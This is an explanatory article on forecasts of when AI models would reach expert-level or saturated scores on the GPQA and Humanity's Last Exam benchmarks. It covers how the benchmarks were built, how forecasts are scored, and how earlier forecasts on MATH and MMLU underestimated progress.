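# Forecasts of when AI would saturate GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and how they fared

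## The two question sets and how a forecast about them is judged

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are benchmarks, meaning sets of questions with a fixed way of marking. Researchers use them to measure how well AI language models handle difficult academic material. Specialists wrote the questions, and anyone can run a model on them and report the percentage it gets right. GPQA appeared in November 2023 and HLE in January 2025, both because older tests were becoming too easy for models. By the time HLE appeared, the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that had once been hard for them.

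Almost as soon as each question set was released, its makers, forecasting platforms and commentators began predicting when models would master it. These predictions are easier to check than most claims about the future of AI because they come down to a percentage on a public test. Judging them is still not straightforward, because GPQA has several figures for expert-level performance, and a forecast can look poor on one measure and decent on another.

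### GPQA

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". The set has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. "Google-proof" means that searching the web should not be enough to find the answer. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. To test whether the questions were Google-proof, David Rein and colleagues, who built the set, also gave them to skilled people from other fields, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

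*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results as 34% correct for the non-experts and 65% for the experts. The expert figure rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognised in hindsight. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 39%. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who runs benchmarking at the research group, uses GPQA as an example of a "high-effort" benchmark because so many experts tried out one another's questions.

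Most scores that developers report are for GPQA Diamond, the smallest of three nested question sets. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists the sets as having 546, 448 and 198 questions. Diamond keeps the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

This selection makes it hard to establish a human score on Diamond. The 65% is for the full set, though writers often give it for Diamond, as *USA* and the score trackers Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* and LabIndex do. The expert validators whom Rein and colleagues used got about 81% on Diamond, but that score is somewhat inflated because questions were chosen for Diamond on the basis of the experts' right answers. People who had no part in the selection make a fairer comparison. OpenAI recruited PhDs to answer the Diamond questions in 2024, and they scored just under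 70%, according to a news article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation of a public collection of tests, gives a consistent figure of 69.7%.

| Who answered | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | any | 25% |
| Skilled non-experts with web access | full set | 34% |
| Experts | full set | 65% |
| Experts, clear mistakes discounted | full set | 74% |
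| PhDs whom OpenAI recruited | Diamond | just under 70% |
| GPQA's own experts | Diamond | about 81% |

A forecast that models will "reach expert level" on Diamond could therefore mean anything from 65% to 81%. OpenAI's o1, the first publicly available reasoning model (a model trained to work through many steps before answering), scored 77.3% in September 2024. That is above every human figure in the table except the last, so whether o1 met such a forecast depends on which figure is used.

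### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE is larger and broader than GPQA, and its makers designed it specifically to challenge AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, offering a $500,000 prize pool to attract good questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The set covers more than a hundred subjects, though about 41% of it is mathematics. Around three quarters of the questions require an exact answer, and the rest offer at least five options, so guessing earns much less than on GPQA. About 14% include an image.

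The organisers first ran each submission through several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed those questions and helped contributors improve them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, reports that this left about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers picked the final set. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI. The organisers then paid outsiders to find errors, and the set ended up at 2,500 questions. They also kept a separate private set to detect models that had merely learned the public questions.

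The first HLE scores were very low, with GPT-4o at 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6% and o1 at 8.0%. Phan and colleagues also list 13.4% for o3-mini, which took only the text questions because it could not read images. The results table gives no human scores, so predictions about HLE mostly use round numbers instead of an expert score. For example, Phan and colleagues called it "plausible" that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

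### Why the first score had to be low

Low first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were to be expected, because the organisers removed the questions that the models of late 2024 could answer and then tested much the same models on the rest. Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as "partially by design". The scores are above zero because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model solves a question one time in five, there is a four-in-five chance that it will fail a single check and the question will be kept, and the model will still solve it one time in five afterwards. For this reason, Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes near the bottom of the scale.

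A score near zero doesn't show how close models are to answering the questions correctly. For example, two sets of 100 questions could each be chosen because today's models fail all of them. The questions in the first set might need one more step of reasoning than the models can manage, while those in the second depend on measurements nobody has yet made. The next generation of models might then score 70% on the first set and still 0% on the second.

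The history of MATH, a set of competition problems, should have made people careful. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recalls in Scale AI's release statement that the best model scored under 10% when he released MATH in 2021. Few people predicted that scores would pass 90% three years later. Burnham says in Epoch AI's podcast that it used to be "too easy" to make a benchmark that started at zero. A low starting score may therefore reflect how the questions were filtered more than how difficult they are.

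GPQA's makers, by contrast, filtered questions against people. Most of the non-experts had to get a Diamond question wrong, but GPT-4 did not. GPT-4's score of 39% was therefore not forced down by the selection of questions, unlike GPT-4o's 2.7% on HLE. It was about 14 points above guessing and 26 below the experts, which shows where GPT-4 stood but not how fast models were improving.

Filtering against models also raises the share of questions with wrong answers. If a contributor supplies a wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the check counts this as a failure by the model and lets the question through. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions have wrong answers and the models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers then have to reduce that share,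 working on material that by design only a few specialists can judge.

### Threshold, ceiling and saturation

People use "beaten", "solved" and "saturated" more or less interchangeably for a test that models do well on, but the words refer to at least three different things.

A threshold is a score named in advance, such as 50% or the expert score. A forecast predicts when the frontier score, which is the best score any AI system has reached so far, will cross it. The ceiling is the highest score a model could get if it were always right. It is below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong or some questions have no single good answer (one estimate for Diamond is about 95%). Saturation is when the leading models score so close to the ceiling that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

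The last definition, from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), requires that the top models be both statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation. For example, five models that all score 12% are hard to rank, but they still miss most of the questions, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

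A test can still distinguish between models after they pass the human score, so reaching that score is not saturation. When o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that it was the first model to beat the company's recruited experts. GPT-4o had scored 50.6% on the same questions, so the test clearly separated the two models, and o1 still had plenty of room to improve. Burnham would date saturation to the winter of 2025, more than a year later. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as "clearly saturated".

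Saturation can be checked using the standard error of a model's score, which is roughly √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*) if the model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right. In September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70%. The gap between first and third is 0.75 points, or one and a half questions out of 198. The standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so it would take a gap of more than 4 points to be reasonably confident that one model was better. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

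Akhtar and colleagues turn this into an index. They divide the gap between the first and fifth model by its standard error to get *R*, then compute exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the top models are bunched together. The index is convenient for comparing 60 benchmarks, but it should be used with some care on a set as small as Diamond. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions by its square root, so Diamond's 198 questions count as about 14 and the standard errors become very large. Five models spread between 77% and 70% would get an index of 0.84, which they class as "high" saturation, although all five would be well short of any plausible ceiling. The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it does not separate this case from real saturation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that high values can occur at low scores. Judging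 when a test is used up therefore requires a separate measure of the distance to the ceiling.

### Kinds of forecast and how to score them

Scoring a forecast requires deciding which result counts, and forecasting platforms write this down beforehand as resolution criteria. A model's score can depend on whether it has tools, meaning that it can search the web or run code, and on whether it takes all the questions or only those without images. In the original HLE paper, the best score was 8.0% on all the questions and 13.4% on those without images.

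The loosest kind of forecast is a remark that something is "plausible" or "likely". It can be compared with what happened but not really scored, because it contains no probability. The Brier score, a standard penalty for yes/no forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the event does not happen, a reader who takes "plausible" to mean 30% would calculate a score of 0.09, while one who takes it to mean 70% would calculate 0.49, more than five times as high.

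In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a model passes 50% by a given date, and a price of 35 cents implies a probability of roughly 35%. Platforms such as Metaculus ask their users for probabilities directly and combine them. Both kinds of forecast can be judged by the Brier score or the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The log score penalizes overconfidence severely. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. Both rules are "proper", meaning forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs. Trading for profit creates a slightly different incentive, and *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that it discourages people from forecasting long-term questions at all. A price for an event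 several years away therefore deserves less trust than one for an event next month.

A weakness of yes/no forecasts is that their scoring doesn't reflect how far a result was from the threshold. If the question is whether models will pass 50% by December, scores of 49% and 9% that month both resolve to "no", and the forecaster gets the same penalty for either.

A median with a range gives more information. The forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and the range might be one that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The simplest measure is the distance between the median and the outcome. To judge the range as well, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend the interval score, which they applied to forecasts of disease. It is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome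 falls outside. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance to the nearer end. Lower is again better. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 50% on a test where models then score 40%. The first gave a range of 35% to 65% and gets 30, the width of the range. The second gave 45% to 55% and gets 60, which is the width of 10 plus a penalty of 50. Their medians were equally far off, but the second forecaster scored worse because the range was much too narrow.

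A large set of forecasts can also be judged by its coverage, which is how often outcomes fall inside the stated ranges compared with how often they should. If only five of ten outcomes fall inside forecasters' 80% ranges, the ranges were too narrow. Coverage alone is easy to game because, as *QuantSightBench* (2026) points out, an infinitely wide range is never wrong. (Metaculus uses "coverage" to mean the share of a question's lifetime during which a user had a forecast standing.) Misses on both sides of the ranges suggest overconfidence, while misses that are nearly all above them suggest that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. No single question can show this, and Metaculus warns that scores on individual questions are not very informative.

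### Ten points or two months

Most of the forecasts about GPQA and HLE give a score and a date, so their error can be measured in two ways. Score error is the forecast score minus the actual score on the forecast date, in percentage points. Timing error is the forecast date minus the date on which models actually reached that score. A forecaster who underestimates progress names a score that is too low and a date that is too late, so the score error is negative and the timing error is positive.

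In an invented example, the frontier score on a test is 8% in January, and a forecaster predicts that it will be 50% by December. The score in December is 40%, and a new model passes 50% in February. The score error is +10 points and the timing error is −2 months. Both errors mean that the forecaster expected faster progress than occurred. The ten-point error looks like a clear miss, and would count as one on a yes/no question, but an error of two months looks rather good for a forecast made almost a year ahead. The forecaster expected a rise of 42 points and the actual rise was 32, so a forecast of no change would have been 32 points too low.

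The delay implied by a ten-point error depends on how fast scores are rising. In this example they rose about 5 points a month at the end. At one point a month, the same error would have meant a delay of ten months. Near the ceiling, even a small score error can go with a long delay. A forecast of 95% may be only two points too high and still come true a year late, or never if the ceiling is 94%. Forecasts about the top of the scale therefore look better when judged by score error, while forecasts made when scores are climbing quickly look better when judged by timing error.

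Frontier scores also stay flat until somebody releases a better model and then jump, so a forecast's error can depend on the release date. If the February model in the example had come out in the last week of December with a score of 52%, the forecaster would have been two points too low instead of ten too high.

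## 2021 to 2023: forecasts on earlier tests that proved too low

People forecasting GPQA in late 2023 or HLE in early 2025 could learn from earlier forecasts. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tried to predict scores on older tests, and language models mostly did better than the forecasters expected, sometimes by a very wide margin. The best-known misses were on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from exams at high school to professional level, and MATH, which has problems from high school mathematics competitions for which the model must produce the answer itself.

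MMLU and MATH are closely related to GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Hendrycks, the first author of MMLU and MATH, also helped make HLE. It was therefore reasonable to think that forecasts for the newer tests might also prove too low. The strength of that inference depends on whether the earlier forecasts missed for separate reasons or because of the same error.

### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley who supervised Hendrycks, commissioned the most cited forecasts. Steinhardt's research group paid for six questions on Hypermind, where professional forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. Two questions were about the geopolitics of AI and four about future capabilities, according to *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, an August 2021 post on Steinhardt's blog, Bounded Regret.

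For the four capability questions, participants forecast the best score any system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The questions covered MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 (a test of recognising actions in video), and a robustness test based on the image collection CIFAR-10, in which an adversary alters the pictures slightly to mislead the model. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000 across the four dates, or about $20 per person for each date with 60 to 70 participants.

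At the time, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters' medians were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023) recall in *Language models surprised us* that Steinhardt thought this was startlingly fast and wasn't sure that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. Someone had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

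| Test and date | Median forecast in 2021 | Result | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | about −49 |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | −43 or worse |

The first-year results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Such ranges should miss one result in ten, but these missed two of four. The forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their MATH forecast was 38 points too low, only slightly better than a forecast of no change, which would have been 43 points too low.

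Models did worse than the median forecast on only one of the four tests, the robustness test. Steinhardt found this a little worrying, since robustness matters for safety and other abilities were improving quickly. The result is weaker evidence about the forecasters, because the error was under four points and within their range. It does show that they didn't underestimate progress on every AI question.

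The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Minerva, the Google model that scored 50.3%, appeared within a day of the deadline. The best published result before that was about 7%, although the Minerva paper also mentions an unpublished one of about 20%. If Google had published a week later, the contest result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high. A week's delay would hardly have changed the timing error, though. The forecasters' medians put 50% at around June 2025, and models reached that score three years earlier.

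Better pay and better software would have improved these forecasts somewhat, but I doubt they would have been enough. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution participants could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen within Lifland's own 90% range without the limit, but that the MATH result would very likely have been above the 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026, using software without the limit, yet the June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of what the group expected for 2026.

 

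Forecasters had decent reasons to expect slow progress on MATH. Its makers had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and concluded that substantial progress would take better algorithms and not just scale. Computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%, which also suggested that the test was hard. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Cotra and Piper's review, argued that these scores made the test look harder than it was. The students had an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand, and many of the problems need little more than putting numbers into a standard method. But researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by 2021, which was a reason for wide forecast ranges. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had also risen quickly, from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

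### The later dates

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the personal forecasts Steinhardt registered for June 2023, after the first results, with those of other forecasters. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so that forecast was slightly too high. The MMLU result was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile, so that forecast was slightly too low. The Metaculus crowd did a little better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks than Steinhardt or Metaculus and again missed MMLU badly, though the MATH result fell within their range. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would already have given 74.2%.

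Steinhardt had also predicted where the gains on MATH would come from, including larger models, better training and improvements in how models write out their steps. Steinhardt later estimated that roughly 11 points came from GPT-4 being larger, better trained and trained on more data, and 8 from extra training on step-by-step solutions, with one point lost because it was trained on a smaller amount of specialised mathematics. Steinhardt had forgotten that new models would have more training data, and had expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, but most of them did.

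The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a method that added about ten points, but that method used training data the contest did not allow. Two months later, another group reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Commenters on Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether to count that score. One objected that a script can try a thousand possible answers to a competition problem, so the score no longer measures problem-solving. Another replied that a model might as well have a calculator built in.

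The 2021 forecasts for MATH were far too low for the last two dates. The best score by the end of 2024 was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The best score by June 2025 was therefore at least that high, but the Hypermind forecasters' range for that date was about 40% to 60%. This supports Hendrycks's remark, in Scale AI's release statement for HLE, that few people had predicted 90% within three years.

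The Metaculus crowd's last forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, which is not very impressive because the question stayed open until 1 January 2025. The crowd's forecasts from August 2023 are more impressive, since its medians for 2024 were already close to 90% on both MATH and MMLU.

Nobody seems to have followed the rest of the contest as carefully. Steinhardt's second review covers only MATH and MMLU, leaving out both vision tests, including the one on which progress had been slower than expected. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), a question with the same June dates, still had no result after it closed in June 2025. The follow-ups therefore make the contest look more one-sided than it was.

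### The tournament of 2022

In June 2022, just as the first results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran until October, and 169 people made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts on AI, pandemics, climate or nuclear weapons, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-term questions. Most of the 172 questions were about long-term dangers, but some were about test scores. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

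*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2025 report, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. For a test score, this presumably means the probability of a result at least that high. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The last row refers to the gold-medal standard that AI systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

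| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, but all three scores landed in the upper half of their distributions, which we would not expect from an unbiased group. The superforecasters did worse partly because they missed recent news. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt blames their failure to predict Minerva, and says they may have run out of time. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning not to underestimate progress, but the group's forecasts were still too low.

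A participant in both this tournament and the Hypermind contest wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's review that they had skipped the MMLU questions because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public. Forecasters without such access were partly guessing how well a finished but secret model performed.

The participants underestimated progress in language models but greatly overestimated progress in climate technology, which suggests that they were not slow to expect change in general. The two groups' median forecasts for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 were $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

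Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which suit both rules.

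This fits a worry in Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that people who practise on short-term questions may unconsciously learn that things change more slowly than one thinks. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% annual chance, which takes 50 years on average to arrive. Until then, forecasters who say 0% have a better record than those who say 2%. A tournament that picks its superforecasters by their past scores might therefore pick people who lean towards no change. This is a plausible explanation for the gap between the two groups on AI, but the tournament did not test it, and Sempere notes that Samotsvety, a group that is also good at short-term forecasting, was relatively bullish about AI.

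### Benchmarks against other measures of progress

Both exercises described so far had only a few questions about AI scores. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

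Prieto looked up where each result fell in the crowd's distribution at the time the question closed. If the crowd has no bias, results are as likely to fall at the 10th percentile as at the 50th or the 90th. Prieto found roughly this pattern across all the questions together, but the results differed by type of question. Benchmark scores were higher than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers were lower. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also a little lower than expected, though not by enough to rule out chance.

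Prieto raises, with doubts, the possibility that AI was improving quickly on tests while its effects on the world lagged behind. Some of the compute questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. Six-month counts of papers may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The compute questions also did not measure spending, which forecasters may have underestimated rather than overestimated. In the 2022 tournament, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra and Piper thought the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

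The crowd was not very accurate in this tournament overall. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of the same kind. A forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely scores zero. When the crowd was too optimistic, the result fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. Its ranges were therefore also too narrow on that side, which suggests overconfidence in addition to any bias about benchmarks.

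Forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress when the language models of 2022 and 2023 arrived, but earlier evidence doesn't show the same pattern. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A smaller set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020 showed no bias either way.

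Cotra and Piper's review, published a month after Prieto's, also covers surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The 2016 answers were fairly well calibrated overall, but the researchers overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language and programming. For example, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it did so in 2021. In the summer of 2022, researchers again predicted that tasks such as writing a high school history essay were years away, but within months ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them.

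The surveys matter because they don't depend on MATH or MMLU. The rest of the review draws largely on Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, so it shouldn't count as further confirmation of either.

### How many errors were there?

Many of these misses overlap. MATH and MMLU appear in Steinhardt's contest, in the tournament, and in Cotra and Piper's review. Hendrycks was first author on both tests, and the same progress in language models raised the scores on each. In 2023, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU and a specially trained version of it set the record on MATH, so someone who failed to foresee GPT-4 would have been wrong about both tests through one mistake.

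How strongly the tournament's results count against its forecasters depends on whether scores on the three tests rose and fell together. A group with sound distributions should give a probability of 20% or less to a result at least as high as the actual one about one time in five. The superforecasters gave roughly 20% or less on all three tests. With sound distributions, this would happen less than once in a hundred tournaments if the tests were independent, and once in five if the scores all moved together. The experts' probabilities were all below 44%, which would happen about one time in twelve with independent tests and more than two times in five with tests that moved together. The actual tests were somewhere between these two cases, probably nearer the second. The superforecasters' forecasts were still likely too low, but the evidence that the experts' were too low is weak.

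A list of the largest misses on new tests will also consist mainly of underestimates, even if forecasters' medians are too high half the time. When the record on MATH was 6.9%, for example, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most 5.8 points, because a record never goes down, but it could be too low by more than 80. Prieto's percentiles avoid this problem and still show benchmark scores coming out higher than forecast, so they are better evidence of bias than the 38-point miss on MATH. However, most of the questions closed during the same few years, so this analysis too may largely reflect one wave of improvement.

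Some forecasters adjusted quickly after seeing that wave of results. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were close in 2023, a year after the first contest had gone so badly, and Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that most of the medians in AI Digest's survey about 2025 were close too. The superforecasters of 2022 had seen the same results but adjusted too little. Someone forecasting GPQA in November 2023 could learn from this to use wide ranges, and that a score near the bottom of the scale could double or triple within a year, but could not tell from the old errors whether the next models would bring another such jump.

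## November 2023 to December 2024: forecasts that models would match experts on GPQA

Rein and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023 and do not seem to have predicted how long it would stay useful. They expected it to help research on "future models significantly more capable than the best existing public models", a phrase Belshaw repeats in *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research*. So they thought it would still be useful for models better than GPT-4, but this does not tell us how soon they expected those models.

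The missing date is less odd given why GPQA was made. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited podcast transcript, Rein says the motivation was scalable oversight, the problem of how people can trust model answers they cannot check themselves. Researchers can study this by giving a non-expert a GPQA question and a model to consult, then checking whether the person answers correctly. The experiment needs a model that is more accurate than the person, and GPT-4 scored 39%, barely ahead of the non-experts' 34%, so the questions would become more useful for this research as models improved.

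AI companies mostly used GPQA to compare their models, and it stops being useful for that once scores are high enough. Rein told Filan (2026), in *47*, a podcast episode recorded in late September 2025, 22 months after GPQA's release, that the set was "mostly saturated or pretty close to it". Other people made the forecasts that gave dates, and most of those were about when a model would beat the experts.

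### A market on beating the experts

The best-documented forecast is Manifold's *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?*, a market that Gabriel Wu opened when GPT-4's score was 39%. Manifold is a prediction market that runs mainly on play money. Wu set the bar at 74% and allowed tools such as web search, any scaffolding (software that guides a model through several steps), and any way of combining repeated attempts. The rules were much stricter about the test than about method, because Wu said in the comments that the 74% referred to the 546-question extended set.

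One trader recalled that the price had been only 50% "with 5 months to go", which would be around the start of August 2024. The best Diamond score the traders mention from that summer was 67.2%, by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To get it, Anthropic ran the model 32 times on each question and took the most common answer.

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond with a single attempt and 78.0% with a vote among 64 attempts. The probability on Manifold rose immediately, but the market stayed open and was still at 85% at the end of November, after 56 people had traded.

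The remaining 15 points mostly reflected doubt about the rules. Developers were reporting Diamond scores, and one trader who searched for outside tests on the extended set found none. Rein and colleagues had themselves advised against using that set. Another trader was 95% sure that o1 with web search would beat the experts on the extended set if anyone tried, but thought there was less than a 25% chance that anyone would check. Multiplying the two gives a probability of less than 24% for the question as Wu had first defined it.

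Wu eventually agreed to judge by Diamond, and had already sold all shares in the market to stay impartial. On those terms the answer was yes. Some traders objected that the stated test was perfectly usable and that Wu should cancel the market if nobody ran it. They had a point, since a trader who bet against the models in the summer might have been relying on the harder version. (The traders argued over whether it really was harder. One quoted an AI search engine that described Diamond as the harder set. Another replied that the search engine often made things up and that the experts had scored better on Diamond, and the first then conceded that Diamond looked easier for experts.)

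### Which experts?

The traders also disagreed about what an expert scores, and each of the three candidate figures has a defect.

The 74% figure does not count the experts' clear mistakes against them. One trader pointed out that a fair comparison would also show the model the right answers and let it take back its own clear mistakes. Another argued that 74% was the test's upper limit, because the experts still disagreed with the official answer on the remaining 26% of questions. That goes somewhat too far, since an expert who still disagrees may be wrong, and a better-informed model could then score above 74%. But the figure does reflect both the experts' skill and the quality of the questions.

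The 81.3% that GPQA's own experts scored on Diamond is only an upper bound on expert accuracy, because GPQA's makers favored questions that those experts had answered correctly when they selected the set.

The 69.7% comes from the PhDs OpenAI recruited and doesn't have that bias. One trader also preferred it because some of the original experts were still working towards their doctorates. A second trader trusted it less because OpenAI had chosen the people its own model then beat. This objection is hard to dismiss because OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many people it recruited or how long they had. Traders also hadn't seen the figure before 12 September, so it cannot have been the threshold they had in mind during the summer. If it had been, a price of 50% would have been strangely low, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was then only 2.5 points short of it.

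| Bar | First result above it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 69.7% on Diamond | o1-preview, 73.3% | 12 September 2024 |
| 74%, applied to Diamond | o1, 77.3% | 12 September 2024 |
| 81.3% on Diamond | o3, 87.7% | 20 December 2024 |
| 74% on the extended set | no published result | none |

The dates also depend on whether the score must come from single attempts by a publicly available model. On 12 September the public could use only o1-preview, an early version of o1, which passed 69.7% with a single attempt but needed a vote of 64 attempts to pass 74%. If only single attempts by available models counted, the date for passing 74% would have moved to December, when OpenAI released the full o1. No model would have passed 81.3% before the deadline, because OpenAI announced o3 in December but didn't release it until the following April.

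The three human scores correspond to 138, 147 and 161 right answers out of 198, and o1 got about 153. The standard error of o1's score is about three percentage points, so its lead over the 74% score is only about one standard error. It was clearly ahead only of OpenAI's recruits, even before allowing for any error in the human scores.

The accuracy of the summer forecast depends on which threshold traders had in mind. A price of 50% means that they thought a crossing before 1 January 2025 was as likely as one after it, so 1 January was roughly their median date. If they meant 74% on Diamond, models reached it three and a half months early, which is a large error for a forecast made only five months ahead. If they meant 81.3%, they were off by twelve days. If they took the reference to the extended set literally, the error can't be measured, because nobody ran that test.

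### A forecast of 87.6% and a result of 87.7%

Forecasting the best score itself avoids the argument over experts. romeodean (2024) asked for such a forecast in *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?*, a Metaculus question that opened on 24 March 2024. The question belonged to a series by the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard, and christian (2024) introduced the series three days later in *AI Benchmarks Series*. Metaculus' *AI Benchmarks* (2024) credits earlier work by Lifland, the forecaster from Steinhardt's contest, with inspiring the series, and lists a prize pool of $0.

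According to a parallel question on Manifold, the best Diamond score on 15 March 2024 was 59.5%, which Claude 3 Opus achieved by majority vote over 32 answers. Any credible public result before 1 January 2025 would count, and developers could enhance the model in any way that didn't involve human help.

The final Metaculus forecast, from 31 forecasters, was 87.6%, and the result was 87.7%. OpenAI had announced o3's score on 20 December, and the question stayed open until the 31st, so forecasters could enter the announced score if they assumed that no model would beat it by the end of the month.

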